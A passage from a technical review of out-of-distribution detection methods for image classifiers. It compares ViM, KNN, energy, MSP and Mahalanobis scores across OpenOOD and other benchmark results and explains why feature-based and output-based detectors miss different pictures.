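| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 |

The combination did better than either term alone on all four sets, and by 6.8 points on OpenImage-O, where the two terms were closest. This is good evidence that the logits and the residual contain different information. ViM came only third on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because iNaturalist pictures had the smallest average residual, at 4.65, compared with 8.16 for Textures. But the size of the residual can't be the whole explanation. OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O had similar averages (5.04 and 5.16), yet adding the residual to the energy score raised AUROC by 7 points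 on OpenImage-O and 20 on ImageNet-O.

The way ImageNet-O was built probably explains some of that difference. According to *In or Out?*, its creators picked images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which puts output-based scores at a disadvantage. Without ImageNet-O, ViM would average 93.25%. The best baseline would then be ReAct combined with the energy score, at 90.34%, and ViM's lead would shrink from 4.3 points to 2.9.

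ViM's AUROC of 98.92% on Textures is less impressive than it looks. *In or Out?* examined 400 pictures from the version that Wang and colleagues used and found ImageNet objects in about 20% of them. A perfect detector would treat those pictures as ID, so its AUROC would be about 90%, the weighted average of 100% on the four fifths that are OOD and 50% on the rest. ViM's AUROC is higher, so it must give low scores to most of the pictures with ImageNet objects too. It may be responding partly to the look of close-up texture photographs, whether or not they show a known object.

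BiT was also the network on which ViM gained the most. On five other networks, ViM again had the highest average AUROC, but it led the best baseline by only 0.2 to 1.7 points. ViM was also much faster than Mahalanobis distance. With the features already computed, it scored all of OpenImage-O in 1.49 seconds, while Mahalanobis distance took 2,135 seconds. That gap would be smaller with CIFAR-10, since Mahalanobis distance would need ten class means instead of a thousand.

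None of these experiments used CIFAR-10, but later benchmarks did. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that ViM has an AUROC of 88.68% on near-OOD images and 93.48% on far-OOD images.

### Where one constant and one subspace fall short

The constant $\alpha$ is the same for every image. Wang and colleagues chose it to give the two terms equal importance, since nobody knows in advance which kind of OOD image will arrive. When they multiplied $\alpha$ by various factors, the original value worked best overall. Other values improved results on some OOD sets, but improving results on all the sets at once was hard.

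However, matching the averages doesn't guarantee that both terms influence the combined score equally. If the virtual logit ranges from 9 to 11 and the energy score from 5 to 15, both may average 10, but most comparisons will depend mainly on the energy score. The constant also depends on the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy training only partly determines. In the example with $\alpha = 5$, adding 10 to every logit would raise the average maximum logit from 10 to 20 and, if the residuals stayed the same, double the weight of the residual.

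*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the residual as class-agnostic, meaning that it ignores which class a picture resembles. All classes share one principal subspace, so a picture whose features are half those of a truck and half those of a frog can have a residual of zero. Only the energy score could then flag it. Typical residuals can also differ between classes. If trucks averaged 3 and the other classes 2, then with $\alpha = 5$ a typical truck would lose 5 more points than a typical picture of another class, and trucks could make up a large share of the false alarms.

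ViM also tends to accept pictures whose features lie close to the origin as ID. At the origin, all ten logits and the residual are zero, which gives a score of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the average score of the training pictures can't be higher than that. This may be why ViM often accepts blank pictures. In *In or Out?*, ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey picture when applied to a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, while MSP rejected them all. ViM failed several such simple tests on at least 21 of the 26 ImageNet networks. Müller and Hein attribute the same failure in Mahalanobis detectors to the weak activations that blank pictures produce, which would fit here too.

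### Nearest-neighbour guidance

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced NNGuide, which corrects the energy score with neighbour similarity instead of the residual:

$$S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_{\text{energy}}(x_i)\cos(x, x_i).$$

The sum covers the $k$ stored training pictures $x_i$ with the largest product of energy and cosine similarity. A training picture with low energy, which may be mislabelled or odd, therefore has little influence. Park and colleagues set $k = 10$ and store a random 1% of the training set.

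Multiplication removes the need for a constant like $\alpha$, because doubling all the similarities doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. It also gives a score near zero to a picture unlike any stored one, however high its energy.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, average AUROC was 90.80% for energy, 90.19% for KNN and 92.89% for NNGuide. Multiplying the energy and KNN scores gave 92.17%, a gain over energy about two thirds as large as NNGuide's. Taking the larger or the smaller of the two scores gave almost exactly the result of one score alone, presumably because their scales differ so much that one is always larger than the other. ViM reached 93.00% in the same test, slightly more than NNGuide. Adding NNGuide's guidance to ViM made little difference. Park and colleagues attribute this to the residual, which already lowers the scores of distant pictures.

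The gains were smaller on low-resolution images. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, NNGuide's average AUROC was 86.39%, compared with 85.47% for energy. Park and colleagues blame the quality of the network's outputs and features, since the method depends on both.

### Statistical fusion of existing scores

ViM and NNGuide each combine two specific sources of information. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) present a more general method that can merge the scores of any set of detectors. They first put the scores on a common scale by converting each into a p-value, the share of ID pictures that score as low or lower. If only 2% of ID pictures have an energy score as low as a new picture's, its p-value for energy is 0.02. They then merge the p-values with methods from meta-analysis and correct for correlation, since similar detectors don't provide independent evidence.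 They argue that simpler conversions, such as rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1, ignore differences in the shapes of the distributions. ViM's $\alpha$ is simpler still, because it matches only the averages.

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) tested four ways of merging scores on the OpenOOD datasets, with 28 detectors to choose from. The simplest is a majority vote. Another uses a copula, a function that joins the distributions of several scores into a joint distribution. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10. The Gram detector looks for unusual correlations between features inside the network.

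| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.80 | 89.75 |
| ViM | 86.35 | 90.39 |
| KNN | 90.75 | 92.66 |
| Gram | 76.51 | 93.20 |
| KNN and energy, joined by a copula | 90.7 | not reported |
| KNN, Gram and ViM, joined by a copula | not reported | 96.8 |

In the first two rows, adding the residual on CIFAR-10 raised AUROC by 0.6 points for far-OOD images and lowered it by 1.5 points for near-OOD images. The size of these effects is uncertain because both ViM figures are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues. The discrepancy may be due to the different subspace dimensions used in the two implementations.

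Combining detectors helped much more on far-OOD pictures than on near-OOD ones. On far-OOD pictures, the best combination beat the best single detector by 3.5 points, but a pair of scores had already reached 96.7%, so adding a third score improved almost nothing. On near-OOD pictures, a majority vote gave the best result, 91.1%, only 0.4 points above KNN alone.

These gains don't seem to require sophisticated statistics. For sets of three or four scores, the copula that worked best treated the scores as independent, and a uniform distribution fitted each score best. Together, these choices amount to rescaling each score linearly to the range 0 to 1 and multiplying the results, which is close to the simple rescaling that Dadalto and colleagues warn against.

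The 3.5-point gain also depends on having some of the OOD test pictures in advance. Novello and colleagues used half of each OOD test set to choose which detectors to combine and the other half to measure the result. They then drew up shortlists using a separate collection of OOD pictures, but still used pictures from the test sets to make the final choice from each shortlist. The copula combinations chosen this way reached between 93.4% and 96.7% on far-OOD pictures.

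## Results on CIFAR-10

OpenOOD v1.5 gives the most direct comparison of the six detectors because it tests them all on the same trained networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times, for 100 epochs each time. The networks' mean accuracy on the ID test images was 95.06%. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each detector's AUROC over the three networks.

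| Detector | Uses | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | outputs | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 |
| Energy | outputs | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | features | 89.80 ± 0.28 | 92.20 ± 0.21 |
| KNN | features | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |
| ViM | both | 88.68 ± 0.28 | 93.48 ± 0.24 |

KNN has the highest AUROC on near-OOD images, and ViM has the highest on far-OOD images. Energy does no better than MSP on near-OOD images. Plain Mahalanobis distance has the lowest AUROC on both, so a detector that uses 512 features can still do worse than one that uses only the outputs.

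The best detectors are only moderately better than MSP. Given one ID and one near-OOD image, MSP ranks them in the wrong order about 12.0% of the time and KNN about 9.4%, roughly a fifth fewer mistakes. When the OOD image is far-OOD, the error rate is 9.3% for MSP and 6.5% for ViM, about 30% fewer mistakes.

### Which gaps exceed the spread between runs

As a rough test, two detectors differ if the gap between their scores is larger than the sum of their standard deviations. On near-OOD images, KNN leads relative Mahalanobis by 0.84 points, and their standard deviations sum to 0.48. Relative Mahalanobis also leads ViM by more than the sum (1.12 against 0.56), and ViM narrowly does the same against MSP (0.65 against 0.53). MSP leads energy by 0.45 points, less than the sum of 0.71, so the two are about equal. Plain Mahalanobis trails energy by 3.38 points, more than the sum of 2.86.

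On far-OOD images, ViM leads KNN by 0.52 points, slightly more than the combined 0.38. KNN is clearly ahead of relative Mahalanobis. Energy, MSP and plain Mahalanobis lie within 1.5 points of one another, and none of the gaps passes the test. Plain Mahalanobis is therefore clearly worse than the output-based scores only on near-OOD images.

Three networks are too few for a precise test. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the reported one. But all the detectors use the same three networks, so some of the variation probably shifts their scores together without changing the gaps between them.

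The spread across the three networks also differs greatly between detectors. Plain Mahalanobis has a standard deviation of 2.40 points on near-OOD images, twelve times that of KNN, although the networks have the same design and similar accuracy. Relative Mahalanobis has a mean 5.6 points higher and a standard deviation of 0.28. Training only one network is therefore much riskier with plain Mahalanobis than with the relative version or KNN.

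The full comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes 20 post-hoc detectors. MSP, the 2016 baseline, ranks fifth on near-OOD images and seventh on far-OOD images. ReAct, which limits unusually high activations, scores slightly below energy on both. ASH, a 2023 method that removes a large share of the activations, reaches only 75.27% on near-OOD and 78.49% on far-OOD images. Changing how the network is trained can help more than choosing a better post-hoc score. LogitNorm, which prevents the network from lowering its training loss just by enlarging the logits, reaches 92.33% on near-OOD and 96.74% on far-OOD images.

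### Scores on each test set

*RankOOD*, a paper on training networks to rank the classes in a consistent order, also lists the OpenOOD scores for each test set. The table gives mean AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.19 | 88.87 | 92.63 | 91.46 | 89.89 | 88.92 |
| Energy | 86.36 | 88.80 | 94.32 | 91.79 | 89.47 | 89.25 |
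| Mahalanobis | 83.59 | 84.81 | 90.10 | 91.18 | 92.69 | 84.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 88.83 | 90.76 | 93.22 | 91.84 | 92.23 | 91.51 |
| KNN | 89.73 | 91.56 | 94.26 | 92.67 | 93.16 | 91.77 |
| ViM | 87.75 | 89.62 | 94.76 | 94.50 | 95.15 | 89.49 |

KNN leads on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365, and ViM leads on MNIST, SVHN and Textures. OpenOOD counts Places365 as far-OOD, but in these results each detector's scores on Places365 and Tiny ImageNet, which is near-OOD, differ by at most a point. KNN is therefore best on the three harder sets and ViM on the three easier ones.

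ViM's lead in the far-OOD average depends on which datasets are included. ViM beats KNN by about 2 points on both SVHN and Textures but trails by 2.3 points on Places365. Without Textures, both would average 92.9%. Over all six sets, weighted equally, KNN averages 92.2% and ViM 91.9%.

Energy's small far-OOD advantage over MSP comes almost entirely from MNIST, where energy is 1.7 points better. Its standard deviation there is 2.53, its largest on any of the six sets. On the other three far-OOD sets, energy is on average 0.1 points better than MSP. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.8 points worse.

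Plain Mahalanobis beats the output-based scores only on Textures, by about 3 points. On Places365 it trails both by at least 4 points. The relative version improves the Places365 score by 6.6 points and lowers the Textures score by only 0.5. Relative Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM all beat MSP on all six sets, though relative Mahalanobis doesn't lead on any of them.

### The 2022 nearest-neighbour comparison

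In the original KNN paper, by contrast, energy performs far better than MSP, and plain Mahalanobis performs about as well as energy. Sun and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, but they tested it on different OOD images and mainly reported FPR95, which here is the share of OOD images accepted.

| OOD pictures | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 59.66 | 54.41 | 9.24 | 27.97 |
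| LSUN, cropped | 45.21 | 10.19 | 67.73 | 18.50 |
| iSUN | 54.57 | 27.52 | 6.02 | 24.68 |
| Textures | 66.45 | 55.23 | 23.21 | 26.74 |
| Places365 | 62.46 | 42.77 | 83.50 | 47.84 |
| Average FPR95 | 57.67 | 38.02 | 37.94 | 29.15 |
| Average AUROC | 90.86 | 93.05 | 86.50 | 94.55 |

KNN has the best average FPR95, although it isn't the best detector on any of the five sets. Mahalanobis is best on SVHN, iSUN and Textures, and energy is best on LSUN and Places365. KNN's average is better because it doesn't do very badly on any set. Its worst FPR95 is 47.84%, compared with 55.23% for energy and 83.50% for Mahalanobis.

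Energy and Mahalanobis differ by less than 0.1 points in average FPR95, but they do badly on different datasets. Mahalanobis accepts only 9% of the house numbers, while energy accepts 54%. On LSUN, Mahalanobis accepts 68% and energy 10%. On Places365, Mahalanobis accepts 83.50%, which is not much better than the 95% that random guessing would accept at this threshold. Its average AUROC is 6.5 points below energy's, a weakness that the average FPR95 does not show.

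A different choice of test sets could easily have changed which detector came first. Without LSUN, Mahalanobis would have the lowest average FPR95, at 30.49%, against 31.81% for KNN. All five sets are far-OOD by OpenOOD's standards. Sun and colleagues tested CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, only with the contrastively trained network, so their results for ordinary training don't show how the detectors compare on near-OOD images.

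### Why published scores differ

Both comparisons include SVHN, Textures and Places365, so the effect of the test pictures can be separated from other causes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also used these three datasets, but it tested output-based scores and not Mahalanobis, KNN or ViM. All three studies used a ResNet-18. The table gives their AUROC scores.

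| Detector | Study | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Sun and colleagues | 91.25 | 88.50 | 88.64 |
| MSP | Zhang and colleagues | 91.46 | 89.89 | 88.92 |
| MSP | Wang, Vaze and Han | 93.65 | 91.35 | 90.77 |
| Energy | Sun and colleagues | 91.22 | 89.37 | 91.02 |
| Energy | Zhang and colleagues | 91.79 | 89.47 | 89.25 |
| Energy | Wang, Vaze and Han | 94.64 | 91.64 | 91.78 |
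| Mahalanobis | Sun and colleagues | 97.80 | 92.91 | 69.56 |
| Mahalanobis | Zhang and colleagues | 91.18 | 92.69 | 84.90 |
| KNN | Sun and colleagues | 95.48 | 94.96 | 89.93 |
| KNN | Zhang and colleagues | 92.67 | 93.16 | 91.77 |

On average over these three sets, KNN does best in both studies that tested all four detectors, followed by energy, MSP and Mahalanobis. The gaps are less consistent, with KNN leading Mahalanobis by 6.7 points in the 2022 paper and by 2.9 in OpenOOD. The order can also change on individual sets. On Places365, energy beats KNN in the 2022 paper but loses to it in OpenOOD.

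#### Training recipes

The networks share a design, but their training differed. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained for 100 passes. Sun and colleagues cut the learning rate in three steps and used a weight decay of 0.0001, while Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly and used a weight decay of 0.0005. Weight decay shrinks the network's weights slightly at each step. Wang, Vaze and Han used the same schedule and weight decay as Zhang and colleagues but trained for 200 passes. Accuracy was 94.21% for Sun and colleagues, 95.06% for Zhang and colleagues, and 95.45% for Wang, Vaze and Han. MSP's average AUROC on the three shared sets rose in the same order, from 89.5% to 90.1% and then 91.9%.

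That fits Wang, Vaze and Han's finding, from comparing training methods on small datasets, that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting OOD pictures. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels (for example, 70% cat and 30% truck), was an exception. It raised accuracy slightly, from 95.45% to 95.81%, but made detection much worse. Average AUROC across their six OOD sets fell from 93.41% to 87.82% for MSP and from 94.53% to 83.48% for energy.

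A change of training recipe can therefore reverse the order of MSP and energy even when the network design and test images stay the same. Wang, Vaze and Han suggest that this happens because Mixup divides the network's confidence between two classes and so lowers its highest outputs. They describe energy and maximum logit as stable under Mixup, but this is true only in their other tests, where the network trains on some of a dataset's classes and the rest serve as unknowns. In those tests, energy's average AUROC was 90.34% without Mixup and 90.59% with it.

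The tests with held-out classes also complicate the finding that energy is no better than MSP on near-OOD pictures. Wang, Vaze and Han trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as OOD, so that the unknown pictures were as close as possible in style to the training data. Energy reached 92.52% and MSP 91.78%. When they trained on four CIFAR-10 classes and took ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, energy's lead grew to 1.9 points. These networks have fewer classes and a longer training schedule than OpenOOD's, and the results don't show which difference matters. Energy's small deficit in OpenOOD may therefore not be typical of near-OOD pictures.

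Differences in training could also explain some of the disagreement about Mahalanobis, whose AUROC on Places365 is 15 points lower in the 2022 paper than in OpenOOD. Even across the three OpenOOD networks, which were trained with the same recipe, its AUROC on this set has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The two papers may also have used different versions of the detector. The 97.80% on SVHN in the 2022 paper would be easier to explain if its Mahalanobis baseline included the altered images or hidden layers that Lee and colleagues used.

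#### Test pictures

Zhang and colleagues excluded two once-popular OOD sets, the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because resizing had left obvious artefacts. A detector can flag these images without recognising anything unusual about their subject. Sun and colleagues used the cropped version of LSUN, so this criticism doesn't apply directly to their LSUN results. Wang, Vaze and Han included both versions of LSUN, but excluding the resized one would barely change energy's average lead over MSP, from 1.1 points to just under 1.1.

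A version of LSUN without the resizing artefacts is much harder to detect than the cropped one. With contrastive training, the KNN detector of Sun and colleagues accepted 21.52% of the artefact-free pictures and 1.78% of the cropped ones. Some of this difference probably comes from the cropping itself, since a small crop may show only part of a scene. The results for plain Mahalanobis also suggest that how the pictures are prepared matters. The detector accepted 6% of iSUN and 84% of Places365. Both datasets contain scenes, so the difference seems too large to be explained by subject matter alone.

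Near-OOD images affect an average the most. In OpenOOD, every detector has its lowest AUROC on CIFAR-100, which is missing from both the 2022 table and the six-set average of Wang, Vaze and Han. Their averages are therefore higher partly because their tests are easier. For MSP, Wang, Vaze and Han report a six-set average of 93.41%, while OpenOOD reports 89.83% over its own six sets. The gap narrows to 1.8 points on the three sets that the studies share.

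#### The two kinds of FPR95

The first two columns of figures come from Sun and colleagues and the last two from OpenOOD, as listed in *RankOOD*. OpenOOD defines FPR95 as the share of ID images flagged as OOD, while the 2022 paper defines it as the share of OOD images accepted as ID. The ranking of MSP and energy reverses between the two measures on all three shared datasets.

| OOD pictures | MSP, OOD accepted | Energy, OOD accepted | MSP, ID flagged | Energy, ID flagged |
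|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 59.66 | 54.41 | 25.82 | 35.12 |
| Textures | 66.45 | 55.23 | 34.96 | 51.82 |
| Places365 | 62.46 | 42.77 | 42.47 | 54.85 |

The two studies also use different networks, but this probably isn't the main reason their FPR95 results differ. MSP's FPR95 on each of these sets differs by 20 to 34 points between the studies, while its AUROC differs by at most 1.4 points.

The two conventions set the threshold at opposite ends of the score range. At the low threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, energy accepts fewer OOD images than MSP. But to reject 95% of the OOD images from Textures or Places365, energy requires a threshold so high that it also rejects more than half of the ID images.

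This also helps to explain the conflicting results for energy in earlier experiments. The 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues and the 2022 paper both fix the share of ID pictures accepted, and energy lowers the average FPR95 by 18 and 20 points respectively. Under OpenOOD's convention, energy is the worst of the six detectors:

| Detector | Near-OOD, ID flagged | Far-OOD, ID flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.17 ± 3.92 | 31.72 ± 1.84 |
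| Energy | 61.34 ± 4.63 | 41.69 ± 5.32 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.90 ± 3.98 | 32.22 ± 3.40 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.89 ± 2.39 | 25.35 ± 0.73 |
| KNN | 34.01 ± 0.38 | 24.27 ± 0.40 |
| ViM | 44.84 ± 2.31 | 25.05 ± 0.52 |

Whether energy improves on MSP therefore depends on which mistake matters more. In the 2020 and 2022 results, energy is better for someone who can tolerate rejecting 5% of ID pictures and wants to let in as few far-OOD pictures as possible. MSP causes fewer false alarms for someone who must catch nearly all OOD pictures. KNN is better than both on average under either convention. Its far-OOD error rate is also 0.78 points lower than ViM's in this table, although the difference is smaller than their combined standard deviations.

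#### Tuning and implementation

OpenOOD's tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet, as does half of its near-OOD test set. Using images from the same source can help a great deal, even when the classes don't overlap. For example, outlier exposure, one of the benchmark's methods, trains the classifier on additional images that it should treat as unknown. Zhang and colleagues took these from ImageNet, the parent collection of Tiny ImageNet. *RankOOD* reports that the method scored 99.11% on Tiny ImageNet but only 90.54% on CIFAR-100, less than a point above KNN, which needs no outlier images.

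Using OOD pictures to choose a setting affects a detector much less than training on them. If this tuning had given KNN an unfair advantage over ViM, we would expect KNN's lead to be larger on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. KNN leads by 1.9 points on Tiny ImageNet and 2.0 on CIFAR-100, so the tuning probably doesn't explain its lead on near-OOD pictures.

Tuning seems to matter more for ODIN, which requires choosing a temperature and the size of the change it makes to each picture. Its AUROC on SVHN is 91.30% in the 2022 paper, 84.58% in OpenOOD and 92.23% in the study by Wang, Vaze and Han. They attribute ODIN's instability to the need to choose the size of the change carefully. MSP has no settings to tune, and its three scores on SVHN differ by at most 2.4 points.

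A detector's scores can differ by even more between implementations. Novello and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 93.20% for the Gram detector, while Zhang and colleagues report 71.73%, although both used OpenOOD's datasets. The two papers' far-OOD scores for ViM differ by 3 points, which is more than ViM's advantage over MSP in OpenOOD.

### Later tables

Several newer papers report the same ranking on CIFAR-10, but not all of them provide new evidence for it. The figures in *RankOOD* for all six detectors are identical to OpenOOD's. The 2025 OODD paper by Yang, Zhu and colleagues also has the same figures as OpenOOD for energy, Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM, and it uses OpenOOD's trained networks for its own method. These tables describe the same three networks, so they can't show whether the ranking would hold for newly trained ones. The OODD paper also defines FPR95 by the share of ID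 pictures accepted, although its baseline figures are from OpenOOD, which uses the opposite convention.

The 2025 experiment by Liang, Hou and colleagues, who proposed LogitGap, is probably not independent of OpenOOD either. They describe their CIFAR-10 network as a ResNet-50, but their average AUROCs for MSP, energy and ODIN exactly match the averages of OpenOOD's ResNet-18 scores over its six test sets. The energy score on MNIST is also identical, and the FPR95 averages agree to within 0.05 points. Their finding that energy has a worse FPR95 than MSP is therefore most likely a repeat of the OpenOOD result, computed with OOD images as the positive class.

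Newer methods have improved on these scores, but not by much on near-OOD images. The table gives AUROC on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark. The figures for TULIP and OODD come from Yang, Zhu and colleagues, and the rest come from *RankOOD*.

| Method | What it changes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | score only | 90.64 | 92.96 |
| ViM | score only | 88.68 | 93.48 |
| GEN | score only | 88.20 | 91.35 |
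| ExCeL | score only | 86.89 | 91.69 |
| TULIP | adjusts scores at test time | 89.67 | 92.55 |
| OODD | learns from test pictures | 90.96 | 95.77 |
| RankOOD | training | 90.21 | 93.19 |
| CRAFT | fine-tuning | 91.11 | 93.94 |

The newer output-based scores GEN and ExCeL do not match KNN in either column. The network trained with RankOOD has a slightly lower near-OOD AUROC than KNN on an ordinary network, but a better FPR95 (31.72% against 34.01%). CRAFT has the best near-OOD result in the table, only half a point above KNN.

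KNN has a higher average AUROC than energy in the 2022 paper, in OpenOOD and in the results of Novello and colleagues. ViM's far-OOD lead in OpenOOD is less secure, because Novello and colleagues found KNN ahead of ViM by 2.3 points.

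## Why the two families miss different pictures

In the 2022 nearest-neighbour comparison, Mahalanobis distance caught most of the house numbers but few of the Places365 scenes, while energy did better on the scenes than on the house numbers. Both scores came from the same kind of network, so they differ mainly because they are computed from different information. Part of the difference follows from the algebra of the last layer, and the rest depends on where a trained network places unfamiliar pictures in its feature space.

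### What the logits leave out

The last layer maps 512 features to ten logits, and a step $v$ in feature space changes those logits by $Wv$. Setting $Wv = 0$ gives ten linear equations in 512 unknowns, so at least 502 linearly independent steps leave every logit unchanged.

MSP misses one more direction, for a total of 503, because softmax ignores any number added to all ten logits. A step $v$ with $Wv = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$ therefore changes the energy score but not MSP. If the rows of $W$ add up to exactly zero, which training pushes them towards, no such step exists, but the rows then span at most nine directions, so the logits already miss 503. MSP does depend on the size of the logits, since dividing logits of 8 and 1 by four lowers the top probability from 0.999 to 0.85. Wang and colleagues are therefore slightly off in describing softmax as discarding that size.

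Every detector reduces a picture to a single number, so many different feature vectors get the same score. Features can move any distance in some directions without changing the logits, so a picture can lie arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have the logits of an ordinary truck. Euclidean distance eventually grows in every direction, and KNN's scaling removes only length. However, distances don't use $W$, so they don't reflect which directions matter for the classes. If an unusual background moves a truck's features in a direction that has no effect on its label, the distance still counts that move in full, and the truck may look OOD.

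The algebra shows only that OOD pictures could differ from ID pictures in the hidden directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest that some do. They detected pictures of house numbers using 503 directions that together held only about 30% of the variation within classes. The house-number pictures varied more than CIFAR-10 pictures even in directions where the training features hardly vary. However, these 503 directions are not exactly the ones the logits miss, since they still carry a little information about the label.

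### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with class vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no bias. The logits are then the first two features, and the third has no effect on the output. The training features are (8, 1, ±0.5) for one class and (1, 8, ±0.5) for the other.

For ViM, the principal subspace is the plane of the first two features, so the residual is the absolute value of the third feature. The maximum logit averages 8 and the residual averages 0.5, so $\alpha = 8/0.5 = 16$. KNN uses $k = 1$. In the table, a high neighbour distance suggests that a picture is out of distribution, while in every other column a low value does.

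| Picture | Features | MSP | Energy | Scaled neighbour distance | $S_{\text{ViM}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (8, 1, 0.5) | 0.999 | 8.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| P | (8, 1, 6) | 0.999 | 8.00 | 0.57 | −88.0 |
| Q | (4.5, 4.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 5.19 | 0.65 | −2.81 |
| R | (2, 0.25, 0.125) | 0.85 | 2.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

P has the same logits as the normal picture, so both output-based scores miss it. Its third feature is twelve times the usual size, which raises its virtual logit from 8 to 96, so ViM flags it. KNN flags it too. Q lies halfway between the classes, and all four scores flag it.

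R's feature vector is the normal picture's vector shrunk to a quarter of its length. KNN misses R because it scales every vector to length one, which undoes the shrinking and makes the distance between the two zero. ViM misses R because the virtual logit falls from 8 to 2 and the energy from 8.00 to 2.16, so the difference between them barely changes. Energy alone flags R easily, and MSP flags it less strongly.

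Without scaling, the neighbour distances of P, Q and R would be 5.5, 4.9 and 6.1, and KNN would catch all three. But unscaled KNN did worse than guessing on Sun and colleagues' contrastive ImageNet network, so dropping the scaling doesn't work in general.

*CORE* proposes a different combination. It splits a feature vector into the part along the predicted class's weight vector and the remainder. For each class, it averages the remainders of some training pictures (about 13 on ImageNet), then measures the cosine similarity between a new picture's remainder and that average direction. It puts this similarity and the energy score on a common scale and adds them. In the example, the similarity is 0.89 for the normal picture and for R, 0.99 for Q and 0.16 for P. The similarity therefore catches P, while energy catches Q and R.

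On real networks, the two terms had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40. *CORE* attributes this low correlation to the two parts of the vector being perpendicular, and calls the terms' failures approximately independent. That claim is too strong, because numbers computed from perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together. But even at a correlation of 0.40, one term accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, so combining them could help considerably.

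### Textures, digits and look-alike objects

Textures behave most like P. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) reports the OpenOOD results for each far-OOD set, with their spread over the three networks. On Textures, ViM's lead over energy is more than five times their combined standard deviations, and the distance-based scores also beat both output-based scores. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet gave striped patterns from the same collection about the same confidence as ID pictures, and that every output-based score they tried performed close to chance.

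These figures measure scores, not where the features lie. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues did find larger residuals for textures than for photographs of species, which fits the comparison with P. It is reasonable to infer from the AUROC figures that the same thing happens inside a CIFAR-10 network.

The two families barely differ on MNIST, where the gaps between energy, KNN and ViM are far smaller than energy's spread across the three OpenOOD networks. On a ResNet-18 in *TriScore*, energy leads clearly on MNIST, at 96.32% against 94.86% for ViM and 93.74% for KNN, but ViM is well ahead on Textures. That network's far-OOD figures for all three detectors are within about 1.4 standard deviations of the OpenOOD means, so it may be one of the same three networks. Either way, the detectors' order on MNIST seems to depend on the training run, while their order on Textures is stable.

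One possible explanation is that MNIST pictures resemble R. A handwritten digit is mostly black, and Müller and Hein suggest that black pictures produce weak activations and therefore short features. Energy would then do well because it falls with length. Results in *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Al Azad, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025) fit this idea. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, energy reached an AUROC of 97.64% on FashionMNIST, which also has black backgrounds, while Mahalanobis distance reached 79.71%. But an AUROC can't confirm that short features are the cause.

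The house numbers in SVHN are also digits, but they come from colour photographs and give the opposite result. Al Azad and colleagues report 95.98% for Mahalanobis distance on SVHN and 90.65% for energy. On Places365, the same Mahalanobis detector reached only 52.94%, against 90.73% for energy. The subject of a picture is therefore a poor predictor of which family will detect it.

Both families can miss an OOD object that looks like an ID one, a failure the three-dimensional example leaves out. If an OOD picture had exactly the features of the normal picture, (8, 1, 0.5), no score computed from those features or their logits could tell the two apart. Li and colleagues found a nearly as extreme case in a ResNet-18 trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck). It labelled 95% of ID pictures correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.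 Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

A network trained on all ten classes had to learn the difference between cats and dogs, so the usual CIFAR-10 test is less extreme. KNN still reaches 89.73% on CIFAR-100. But having many classes doesn't remove the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* collects OOD pictures from ImageNet's own validation set. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID pictures, all 21 post-hoc detectors accepted most of the OOD pictures on every supervised network tested.

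It is less clear why KNN leads on look-alike sets. One guess is that many look-alikes fall between two classes, as Q does. Blurred or ambiguous ID pictures fall there too, and MSP gives both kinds a low score. KNN could be less likely to flag the ambiguous ID pictures if the training set contains similar ones. Testing this would require comparing the neighbours of the pictures that MSP and KNN rank differently.

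### Neural collapse

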